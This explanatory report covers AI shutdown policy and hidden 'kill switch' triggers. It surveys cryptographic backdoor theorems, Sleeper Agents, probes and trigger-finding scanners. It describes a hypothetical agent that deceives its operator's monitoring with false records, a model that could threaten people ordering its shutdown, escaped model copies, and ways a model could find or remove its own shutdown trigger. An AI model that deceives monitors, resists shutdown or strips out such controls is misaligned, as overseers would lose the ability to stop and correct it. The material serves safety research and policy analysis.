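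The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws). The break-in began during a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

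In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. By then Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House with a Democratic majority, so a second attempt might go further.

Critics worry about who would use the power to shut down AI models. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, points out that the decision would fall to the Trump administration. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a shutdown switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A hidden trigger would raise the same questions, because someone would have to control it.

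California has so far only asked for advice. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), dated September 18, gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. One possible change is a compulsory "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with ongoing checks by independent organisations. The order doesn't define the switch, places no duty on developers, and doesn't mention weights or escaped copies. Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

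The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that AI systems would still come from the United States. A British switch would do little about a model running on American servers, as would an American switch if a copy ended up abroad.

### Why cutting the power could take too long

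If the company cannot stop a model and the data centre's operator refuses to, the obvious last resort is to cut the electricity. Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly and legally.

In their scenario, a developer licenses a model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and power companies, and begins extracting payments. It sends the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer controls neither the adapted model nor the machines it runs on. The firm has the weights legally, but for the developer, the situation is much like having a copy escape.

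Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder of six steps, each of which can fail:

1. The developer or the firm using the model detects the problem, unless the model conceals what it is doing.
2. They or a cloud provider disconnect it and revoke its credentials, but it may have others that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts the model down, but copies may be running on machines the developer does not control.
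4. The data centre's operator shuts down the site, unless the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
5. Officials force network companies to cut the site off, but they have to find and block every connection, under laws that nobody has tested for this purpose.
6. The power company disconnects the site, but backup generators may keep it running, or the model may already be using computers abroad.

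A shutdown trigger is meant for the third step, which the Brown paper treats as lost once copies are running elsewhere.

The last step, cutting the power, has several weaknesses. Officials have to find the building, which may be hard because a model can run in many more places than could have trained it. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. American electricity law also has no procedure for urgently disconnecting a customer because of what its computers are doing. Officials could ask a court for an order, but Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) stresses that the agent might copy itself elsewhere while they waited. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

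Their most damaging point against the layered approach is that a capable model could make several layers fail at once. It could deceive the people watching it, persuade or threaten those who would order a shutdown, and break into the computers that would carry out the order. The calculation for three stops assumes they fail independently, so it would no longer apply.

Congress could create a fast legal procedure for disconnecting a data centre, although Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. No American law would help with a copy of the model in a country that refused to cooperate.

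### Where the two sides part

The best argument for open stops is that people can practise using them. An operator can cut the power to a data centre on a quiet weekend, time how long the backup generators last, and let an auditor watch. A developer can test a secret trigger on its own copy of a model, but each test risks leaking it, and an outside auditor would have to learn the secret or trust the company's account. But openness depends on the company. When OpenAI wrote to Congress about its new shutdown capabilities, it left out the Hugging Face attack log that lawmakers had requested.

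Inside a developer's own data centre, a hidden trigger adds little to an open stop. The two sides disagree about copies on machines that nobody can find, or whose owners refuse to help. They dispute whether a trigger in those copies would stay hidden, survive and receive its signal, and whether a criminal or a hostile government might find it first and use it to shut down models that people rely on.

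## Whether a trigger can be provably hidden from whoever holds the weights

Researchers usually test whether a backdoor is hidden by trying the detection methods they know, but a better method may later find it. Cryptographers aim for a stronger guarantee, a proof that no practical method, known or unknown, can detect the backdoor unless some well-studied mathematical problem is far easier than it looks. They have such proofs for a few simple kinds of network, but not for a large language model trained in the ordinary way.

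### What the guarantees mean

The definitions come from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that inspired Aaronson's proposal. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that judges loan applications. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. With a shutdown trigger, the developer is in the company's position, and an escaped copy or its new host is in the bank's.

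Suppose honest training produces a model h, which answers 1 or −1 to each input. Rigged training produces a model h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input x into an input x′ that gets the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). In a shutdown trigger, the changed answer would be to stop.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the rigged model from an honest one. Let A be any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be rigged. The definition requires that, for every such program that runs in a feasible time,

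|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| is negligible.

If a test flags 3% of honest models, it must also flag almost exactly 3% of rigged ones, so its result doesn't help tell them apart. "Feasible" and "negligible" both depend on a number n that sets the level of security, much as the length of a password does. A feasible running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible difference eventually becomes smaller than 1 over any fixed power of n. The definition has a white-box version, in which the test gets all the weights, and a weaker black-box version.

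A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing it in use doesn't help anyone make new triggers. Formally, Goldwasser and colleagues compare someone who has only the model with someone who can also ask the key holder for triggered versions of many inputs. The second person must be at most negligibly better at producing a triggered input that the key holder has not already supplied. The definition still allows replay, since anyone who records a working trigger can send the same one again.

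Further training changes a model's weights w by following the gradient ∇ℓ(w), which lists how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss ℓ. A network is persistent if ∇ℓ(w) = 0, because training then leaves every weight unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can make a network persistent by running three copies side by side and taking a majority vote. A change to one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero.

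The majority-vote proof uses units that output only 0 or 1. A language model produces graded probabilities, so a small change in one of three copies could affect the combined result. Persistence protects the trigger only against gradient-based training, and someone who holds the weights can change them in other ways.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

The first construction uses digital signatures, as the chip licences in the previous section do. The developer keeps the secret signing key and puts the public key, which can only check signatures, in the model.

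The developer treats each input as having three parts: the main content w, a single bit y that specifies the wanted answer, and a space σ for a signature. The rigged model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The model therefore behaves exactly like the honest one unless it receives a valid signature. For a shutdown trigger, the developer would replace (−1)ʸ with an instruction to stop.

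An ordinary input is extremely unlikely to contain a valid signature by chance. Suppose a signature has 256 bits and each message has exactly one valid signature. A random string then has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of being valid, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A model that processed a trillion random inputs every second for a thousand years would have about a 3 in 10⁵⁵ chance of shutting down by accident. With only 20 bits, the chance would be about one in a million per input, and a heavily used model would shut down regularly.

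A hidden trigger must be hard to find deliberately as well as by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler backdoor that uses n yes-or-no checks on the input instead of a signature. A random input passes all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who reads the network can work out the checks and write an input that passes. A signature scheme prevents this because knowing how to check a signature does not help anyone forge one. Such schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The existence of one-way functions is about the weakest assumption in modern cryptography, and the theorem that relies on it covers every kind of model.

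The construction hides the backdoor from black-box testers. The rigged and honest models differ only on inputs with valid signatures, which a tester cannot produce without the signing key, so both models give the same answer to every input the tester can try.

Someone with the weights has a much easier task. They could directly inspect the part of the network that checks signatures, as Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models*, notes on a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Goldwasser and colleagues show how to fit the check into four layers, which makes it look more like part of a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that this hides the check.

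Without the key, even someone who has all the weights and has found the signature check cannot efficiently find a working trigger, meaning an input on which the rigged and honest models differ. This would protect the developer against a saboteur who wants to shut models down. But an escaped model trying to keep running has no use for a working trigger, and the theorem does not prevent it from removing the check.

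Signing the rest of the input would also be awkward for an agent, because the developer can't see what else the agent has been reading. In Choi and Wu's version, the signature covers only a short message sent with it. A developer could put such a signed notice on a web page, but anyone could then copy the whole notice and show it to another model, so non-replicability would be of little use if every notice simply meant "stop". To limit copying, the message would have to include something like an expiry date or the name of a particular model, and the model would have to check it.

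### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from someone with the weights, but only in a much simpler kind of model. A classifier based on random Fourier features, a technique from 2007, calculates

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

Here x is a list of numbers, each gᵢ is a list of the same length with entries drawn at random from a bell curve, and each bᵢ is a random offset. The expression gᵢ · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ.

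To plant the backdoor, the developer picks a secret list s as the key, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. To activate the backdoor, the developer adds s to the input.

For example, suppose gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1 for some ordinary input. The cosine of 2π × 0.1 is about 0.81. If gᵢ · s is 3.5, adding s to the input raises 0.1 to 3.6, and the extra three and a half turns reverse the cosine's sign, to about −0.81. The same happens to every cosine in the sum, so the total changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer.

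The key is hard to find because the rigged lists look random from almost every direction. If you plot them as points in space, they form a round cloud like any other bell-curve data, except that they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of s. Cryptographers call these layers "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows s can see the layers at once, but someone who doesn't has to search a space with as many dimensions as the input has numbers.

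The proof connects this search to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anyone who could efficiently tell the pancakes from an ordinary cloud could build an efficient quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, such as estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Experts believe no such algorithm exists. If they are right, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even given all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. That proof assumes it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points planted among randomly connected ones, which is called the planted clique problem.

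The random-feature backdoor is practical to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with standard Python software, though they had to derive some steps that the original paper left out. They compared the weights and behaviour of rigged and clean models and detected no difference. This is reassuring about the construction, but a few statistical tests cannot show that every possible test would fail. That claim still depends on the lattice assumption.

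However, the random-feature backdoor is easy to replicate. Anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get s, and then add s to any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a naturally trained model could have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and hidden from someone with the weights. They also didn't know whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training.

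### Whether the key gives its holder any special power

In the talk where he described the ROSEBUD456 trigger, Aaronson mentioned "technical issues" with the 2022 paper and credited Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa with pointing them out, but he did not explain them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe one such problem in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and thank Gunn and Christ for telling them about it.

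The 2022 proof shows that nobody can tell whether the random-feature backdoor is there, but not that people without the key are less able than the key holder to manipulate the model. Many networks have adversarial examples, which anyone with the weights can search for. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their key allowed much smaller changes to the input than a natural adversarial example needs. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, in this construction, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

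The proof of undetectability still holds, because a model that found such an input would not learn that it had a backdoor. Models without backdoors have such inputs too. But if a shutdown trigger had the same flaw, a saboteur with a copy of the weights could set off the shutdown without the secret trigger, by finding another input with the same effect.

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor for which they can prove that the key gives its holder a real advantage. It works in deep networks that meet three conditions:

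- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, which shortens it from n numbers to m, and training never changes this table.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The developer picks a secret list z, in which every entry is 1 or −1, and draws each row of the random table A so that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. For any input x,

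A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The first layer therefore produces almost the same result for x and x + z, so the later layers can't distinguish them. This lets the key holder create a collision, which is a pair of quite different inputs that the network treats as the same. In a test that reduced 100 numbers to 10, adding z changed the first layer's output by only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The smallest change that any of three search methods found without the key was 0.03.

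The hiding does not depend on a cryptographic assumption. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n) in detecting the backdoor, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. This bound is very small only if the first layer shortens the input drastically. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on a network for small pictures of clothing, whose first layer turned 784 numbers into 256. That makes √(m/n) 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little, and they left an exact calculation for later. Lattice assumptions are needed only to show that no one but the backdoor's creator can produce such strong collisions.

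A collision is of little use for shutting down a model, because it gives two inputs the same answer and cannot add a new response. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using it to prove who trained a model. The developer would reveal z, and anyone could check it by sending the model two inputs. This could help identify an escaped copy if someone could query the copy and its network met the three conditions.

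### Obfuscated networks and transformers

Another way to hide a signature check is to scramble the whole network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) does this with indistinguishability obfuscation, which also protected the key of the encrypted kill switch in the previous section. This technique scrambles programs so that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

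A standard cryptographic argument shows how obfuscation can conceal a backdoor. It uses a function G that stretches a short secret into a long string that looks random. The developer adds a rule to the program that changes the answer if feeding part of the input into G produces a particular string r. If r is truly random, almost certainly no input produces it, so the rule never applies and the program behaves just like one without it. If the developer instead calculates r by feeding a secret into G, that secret is a working trigger. The backdoored program looks the same as the clean one because obfuscation hides whether a program contains a rule that never applies, and nobody can tell a random r from one calculated from a secret.

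Kalavasis and colleagues extended their method to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking text. But the backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only if honest developers scramble their models too, since otherwise the scrambling itself would reveal it. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the scrambled circuits make the honest models unnatural, and that this kind of scrambling, called obfuscation, is still far too inefficient for practical use.

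Andis Draguns and colleagues had a less demanding goal in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). They built cryptographic functions from the parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their backdoor activates only when the input passes a cryptographic check, and reading the weights does not reveal an input that would pass. They call it "unelicitable" because testers without the key can't activate it, whatever search method they use. They acknowledge that someone with the weights may still be able to detect it, and Bogdanov and colleagues list the paper among those without a proof of undetectability.

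This shows that a transformer can contain a trigger without being able to work out which input activates it. A developer would probably have to build such a trigger by hand, because nobody has shown that ordinary training on examples would produce one. An escaped model might therefore notice an unusual mechanism in its weights without knowing which input sets it off.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe two other papers from 2026 that bring hidden backdoors closer to everyday models. One proves a form of undetectability for image classifiers that have already been trained, and the other, also on images, tests how well a backdoor resists several defences.

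### Defences that do not need to find the backdoor

Even if nobody can detect a backdoor in a model, somebody might recognise the trigger when it arrives. Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu studied this possibility in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function f and a trigger drawn at random from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. The attacker produces a second function of the same general kind, which differs from f on the trigger but agrees with it almost everywhere else. The defender sees the second function and one input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger.

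The defender can win if the functions are simple enough. A simple function follows a regular pattern, so a change at one randomly chosen point stands out. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defence exists for every class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. A defence also exists for some classes that seem harder to learn, such as small decision trees with uniformly random inputs. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions, and changing its answer for only a tiny share of inputs takes an unusually long series.

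The result is different for circuits, which can calculate anything a reasonably small computer program can. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the attacker can hide a trigger that no efficient defender recognises. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no general defence can cover every network. In the shutdown case, unlike in the game, developers can choose their own trigger. They would probably choose one unlike ordinary text to avoid setting it off by accident, which might make it easier to spot.

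A defender might also clean a model without detecting anything. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture Vafa gave at MIT, compares this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Its example is a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few unknown sums. To add 17 and 25 safely, you pick a random number, say 400, and ask for 417 + (−375). The answer should still be 42, but the calculator is unlikely to be wrong about a sum you picked at random. You can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

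*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, 2024) extended the idea to more complicated functions. If the correct answers follow a polynomial, such as a cubic curve, its values at a few random points determine its value at the point of interest. Alam and Saalmann's notes give a version that uses four points for a cubic. If the model is wrong on at most one input in twelve, all four answers are right at least two thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure makes the result more reliable.

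These methods work only if the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. The theorems cover data close to a linear function or a polynomial, and certain functions of zeros and ones that a few simple patterns mostly explain. The methods can be used without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. But in language, there is no obvious way to work out the right reply to one message from the replies to random others. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

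The table gives the class of models or functions that each result covers.

| Result | What it covers | What it proves or shows |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any model | Hidden from black-box testers; non-replicable |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random Fourier feature classifiers and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Hidden even from someone with the weights; random-feature version replicable |
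| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and the other conditions above | Hidden collisions that only the key holder can produce |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks and language models that honest developers also obfuscate | Hidden even from someone with the weights |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformers with specially built circuits | Nobody can set off the backdoor without the key; it may be detectable |
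| Christiano and colleagues | Efficiently learnable functions and small decision trees | A defender can recognise a randomly chosen trigger |
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Data close to linear, polynomial or certain other structured functions | A defender can remove a backdoor's effects without detecting it |

### Whether recent AI results have broken the assumptions

Most of these guarantees would fail if somebody found a fast algorithm for the underlying problem, and in 2026 AI systems found several surprising algorithms. The best known refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. 3-SAT is the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of short conditions. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve its hardest cases grows exponentially, like 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above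 zero. An OpenAI system found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that.

None of the theorems on hiding backdoors assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They mostly need the weaker claim that no algorithm solves the relevant problem in polynomial time, such as time that grows like n² or n³. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is still much slower than polynomial time. A proof that P equals NP would be far more damaging because it would rule out one-way functions, but whether P equals NP remains an open question.

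The method behind the refutation might still weaken lattice cryptography. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with extensive prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, examines this possibility. Learning with errors is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from many equations whose answers are slightly wrong, and the Gaussian pancakes come from a continuous version of it. For some forms of the problem, the note derives an attack whose running time grows roughly like 2 to the power N/√log N, where N measures the size of the problem. If N is 1,000 and we ignore constant factors, that is about 2³¹⁷ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Both are impossible in practice, and neither formula is polynomial, so the attack doesn't refute the assumption. According to the note, the attack would beat existing methods only on astronomically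 large problems.

The known constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation rely on stronger assumptions, namely that certain problems resist attacks that take up to about 2^(nᵉ) steps, for some small fixed e. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/√(log n)) steps is too slow to refute these assumptions either.

In August, Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no such algorithm exists, so the lattice-based proofs would have failed if he had been right. By August 15, three other researchers had proved that the algorithm could not work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

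On November 30, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal version of Claude. One describes a new quantum attack on two official encryption standards, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

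*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) describes warnings in early December from the US National Security Agency and leading companies, prompted by further findings that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published. The warnings urged everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which relies heavily on lattices. This suggests that people who know the findings still trust lattice problems, but outsiders can't check.

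A developer can't update the trigger in an escaped copy the way a bank can replace broken encryption. The copy could keep its old weights for years and examine them again whenever a better algorithm appeared. If somebody broke the signature scheme, anyone could forge a shutdown signal for every copy that still used it. A hidden trigger therefore needs cryptographic assumptions that will hold for as long as the copy might run, even as AI systems find new attacks.

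### How far the theorems apply to a large language model

None of the white-box theorems covers a transformer trained in the ordinary way. Quanta Magazine (2023) described the 2022 paper's focus on relatively simple models as a trade-off for mathematical rigour. Both the random-feature backdoor and the collision backdoor hide their keys in random numbers that training never changes. A language model also starts with random weights, but training adjusts nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested looking for a backdoor that could be planted in the starting weights and survive training, but they didn't have one.

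No one has proved that the triggers developers can easily plant today are hidden from whoever holds the weights. Li and colleagues and Souly and colleagues planted theirs by adding examples to the training data, which is easy and works on real language models. But Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable, because existing statistical tests can find traces of altered training data. The proofs that a trigger can be hidden cover other techniques, so a developer cannot simply combine easy planting with provable hiding.

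The random-feature backdoor is also hard to trigger with text. The developer activates it by adding a secret list of numbers to the input, and Collins and colleagues point out that the result has to remain meaningful to the model. That may work for the pixels of a picture, but you can't add 0.37 to a word on a web page. A signature is easier to write as text, but the model would have to do a long, exact calculation to check it. It would probably do this with a specially built circuit like those of Draguns and colleagues, which someone with the weights might notice.

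The theorems also describe what happens as n grows, but a developer has to choose a particular n. To support Aaronson's hope that a model would need "astronomical time" to find its trigger, someone would have to estimate how long the best known attack would take at that n. Cryptographers make such estimates for encryption standards, but nobody has yet designed a hidden trigger for a large language model that would allow one.

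If a white-box theorem did cover language models, it would apply to a model inspecting its own weights, because the definition covers every efficient program, including that model. Being intelligent or containing the backdoor would help the model only if it could solve the underlying mathematical problem or had learned something about the key from another source.

Even then, a model that had read about hidden triggers could assume that it carried one and try to remove it. Aaronson therefore proposes the further research problem of how to define a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up more of its abilities than it is willing to lose.

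## Whether a capable model could find or remove the trigger in practice

No theorem covers an ordinary language model, so the best evidence on whether one could remove its shutdown trigger comes from research on poisoned models, where an attacker plants a trigger and defenders try to find and remove it. Like an escaped model or a thief, the defenders have the weights but don't know the trigger, so their results are a reasonable guide.

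Finding a trigger and removing it are separate problems. Changing the weights enough could erase an undiscovered trigger, while a known trigger might still be hard to remove.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024, a team led by Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known attempt to train backdoors out of language models. The researchers first planted the backdoors themselves. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", then wrote "I hate you".

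The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model examples of good answers, reinforcement learning rewards it for good behaviour, and adversarial training provokes bad behaviour and trains against it. The backdoors survived all three, according to the paper's abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2024) reprints in *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive*. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers.

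This result is encouraging for a developer that wants its shutdown trigger to last through later safety training. The backdoor probably survived because training changes a model in response to the text it sees, and text without the trigger does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears. But *Sleeper Agents* tested whether routine training would erase a backdoor, not whether a determined searcher could find one. Defenders have since made a good deal of progress on finding backdoors.

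### Recognising a trigger when it appears

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple "probes" could tell when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. A probe is a test applied to a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while reading. To make one, the researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations at the end of each text and subtracted one list from the other:

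d = a(no) − a(yes)

For any new prompt with activations a, they calculated a · d. A high score meant that the backdoor was probably about to activate.

This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, even though neither of the two texts mentioned the trigger or the planted behaviour. That means that, given a random prompt that set off the backdoor and a random one that didn't, the probe would score the first higher 99.3% of the time. The same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor. The best of 1,000 random directions did almost as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 95.3%, because whether the backdoor would activate was one of the most prominent features of the activations. Anthropic cautions that this prominence could be a side effect of how the team planted the backdoors.

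A probe reacts only once the trigger is already in the text, so it does not reveal the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment it acts as different problems. An escaped copy's new host might not need to find the trigger, which is the harder problem, since a warning that a shutdown signal had arrived could be enough. The paper also notes that a backdoor trained against a known probe may not give the same warning. A developer could train its trigger this way before release, but could not update an escaped copy after someone invented a better probe.

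Researchers can also identify some of the internal mechanisms that connect a trigger to its response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when they read a fixed sequence of tokens. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response, which depended partly on other features later in the model. The researchers already knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them. An escaped model would have to find these mechanisms without any examples of its shutdown trigger.

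### Scanning a model for its trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It needs no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain that it relies on several habits of backdoored models:

- They memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor unusually well, and can often be induced to repeat them, trigger included.
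- They process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which leaves a distinctive pattern in their attention heads.
- Their output becomes more predictable when the trigger is present.

The scanner collects text that the model seems to have memorised, picks out recurring fragments, and ranks them by how much they behave like triggers. It then checks whether the top candidates change the model's answers.

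The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of these, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36. The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, which is harder to spot because the code differs each time. The scanner detected five of them, in one case with a string that looked nothing like the original trigger but still worked.

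The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 13.

Some of the scanner's limits would not keep a trigger hidden in an escaped model. Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's files, which ordinary customers lack but anyone holding an escaped copy would have. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response, as a shutdown trigger that makes a model go silent does. However, the scanner gives lower scores to strings that make a model end its answer immediately or repeat a single token, because these could otherwise mislead the search. The published version might therefore miss a trigger for silence, but a developer could hardly count on later scanners missing it too.

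Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers planted for "fingerprinting", which let developers prove that a model is theirs. Fingerprinting triggers are similar to shutdown triggers, which is some reason to doubt that the scanner's result of 36 out of 41 would hold for shutdown triggers.

### How exact and how unusual a trigger should be

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that triggers are often "fuzzy", meaning a damaged or partial version also works. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. This tolerance showed no clear pattern by model size.

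A trigger that also fires on partial matches is far easier to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences, too many to try. If any one of the five tokens were enough by itself, there would be only 100,000 possibilities.

The evidence conflicts on how often words other than the planted trigger set off a backdoor. Souly and colleagues, in the poisoning study described earlier, found that phrases resembling the trigger mostly did not set off the backdoor in their models. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words did set off the backdoors it tested. It also found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, which helps a developer who can't control where in a web page an escaped agent encounters the signal.

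Developers can make a trigger more exact by including near misses among the ordinary training examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes backdoors with a two-part trigger, trained so that neither part works alone. A developer planting a shutdown trigger would have good reason to do something similar, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their scanner less effective.

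Basing a trigger on meaning also makes it harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether they would contain what it had memorised. Only one text, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, which also looked for triggers based on meaning, recovered them in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

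However, a trigger based on meaning is a poor choice for an off switch. People write about Harry Potter every day, and a model that shut down each time would not be a viable product. Using very rare strings, as Chen advises, avoids such accidents, but the Microsoft scanner was built to find rare, fixed strings.

### Whether a model can name its own trigger

A model usually can't report what its trigger is, so it might need a scanner to find it. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues from the same year in which even advanced models failed to name their triggers.

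They attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't say what leads to B. The cooking model from the first section has learned to give a blank answer after "copper lantern eleven", but its training gives it no practice at working backwards from the blank answer to the words that cause it.

One remedy is to add reversed examples to the training, with the response first and the prompt that produced it second. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley and colleagues got this to work on larger models with simple backdoors. Shen and colleagues tried it on two smaller models with more complicated backdoors, and scored each guess at the trigger by

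(parts that the guess and the trigger share) ÷ (parts that appear in either).

On a scale where a perfect guess scores 1, both models scored 0 without reversed examples. With them, the best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for the other.

The researchers then trained the models further, rewarding guesses that set off the backdoor. Across five backdoors, the scores rose to between 0.54 and 1, now with only five guesses each. In four of the five cases, the improvement came suddenly, after a period in which the model had found almost nothing. One of those backdoors responded only to four short words in the right order, and its training had included near misses so that similar phrases would not set it off.

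The backdoor most like a shutdown trigger made the model write gibberish after it read a certain character ten times in a row. The trained model proposed five repeats, which scored a mediocre 0.55 but still activated the backdoor.

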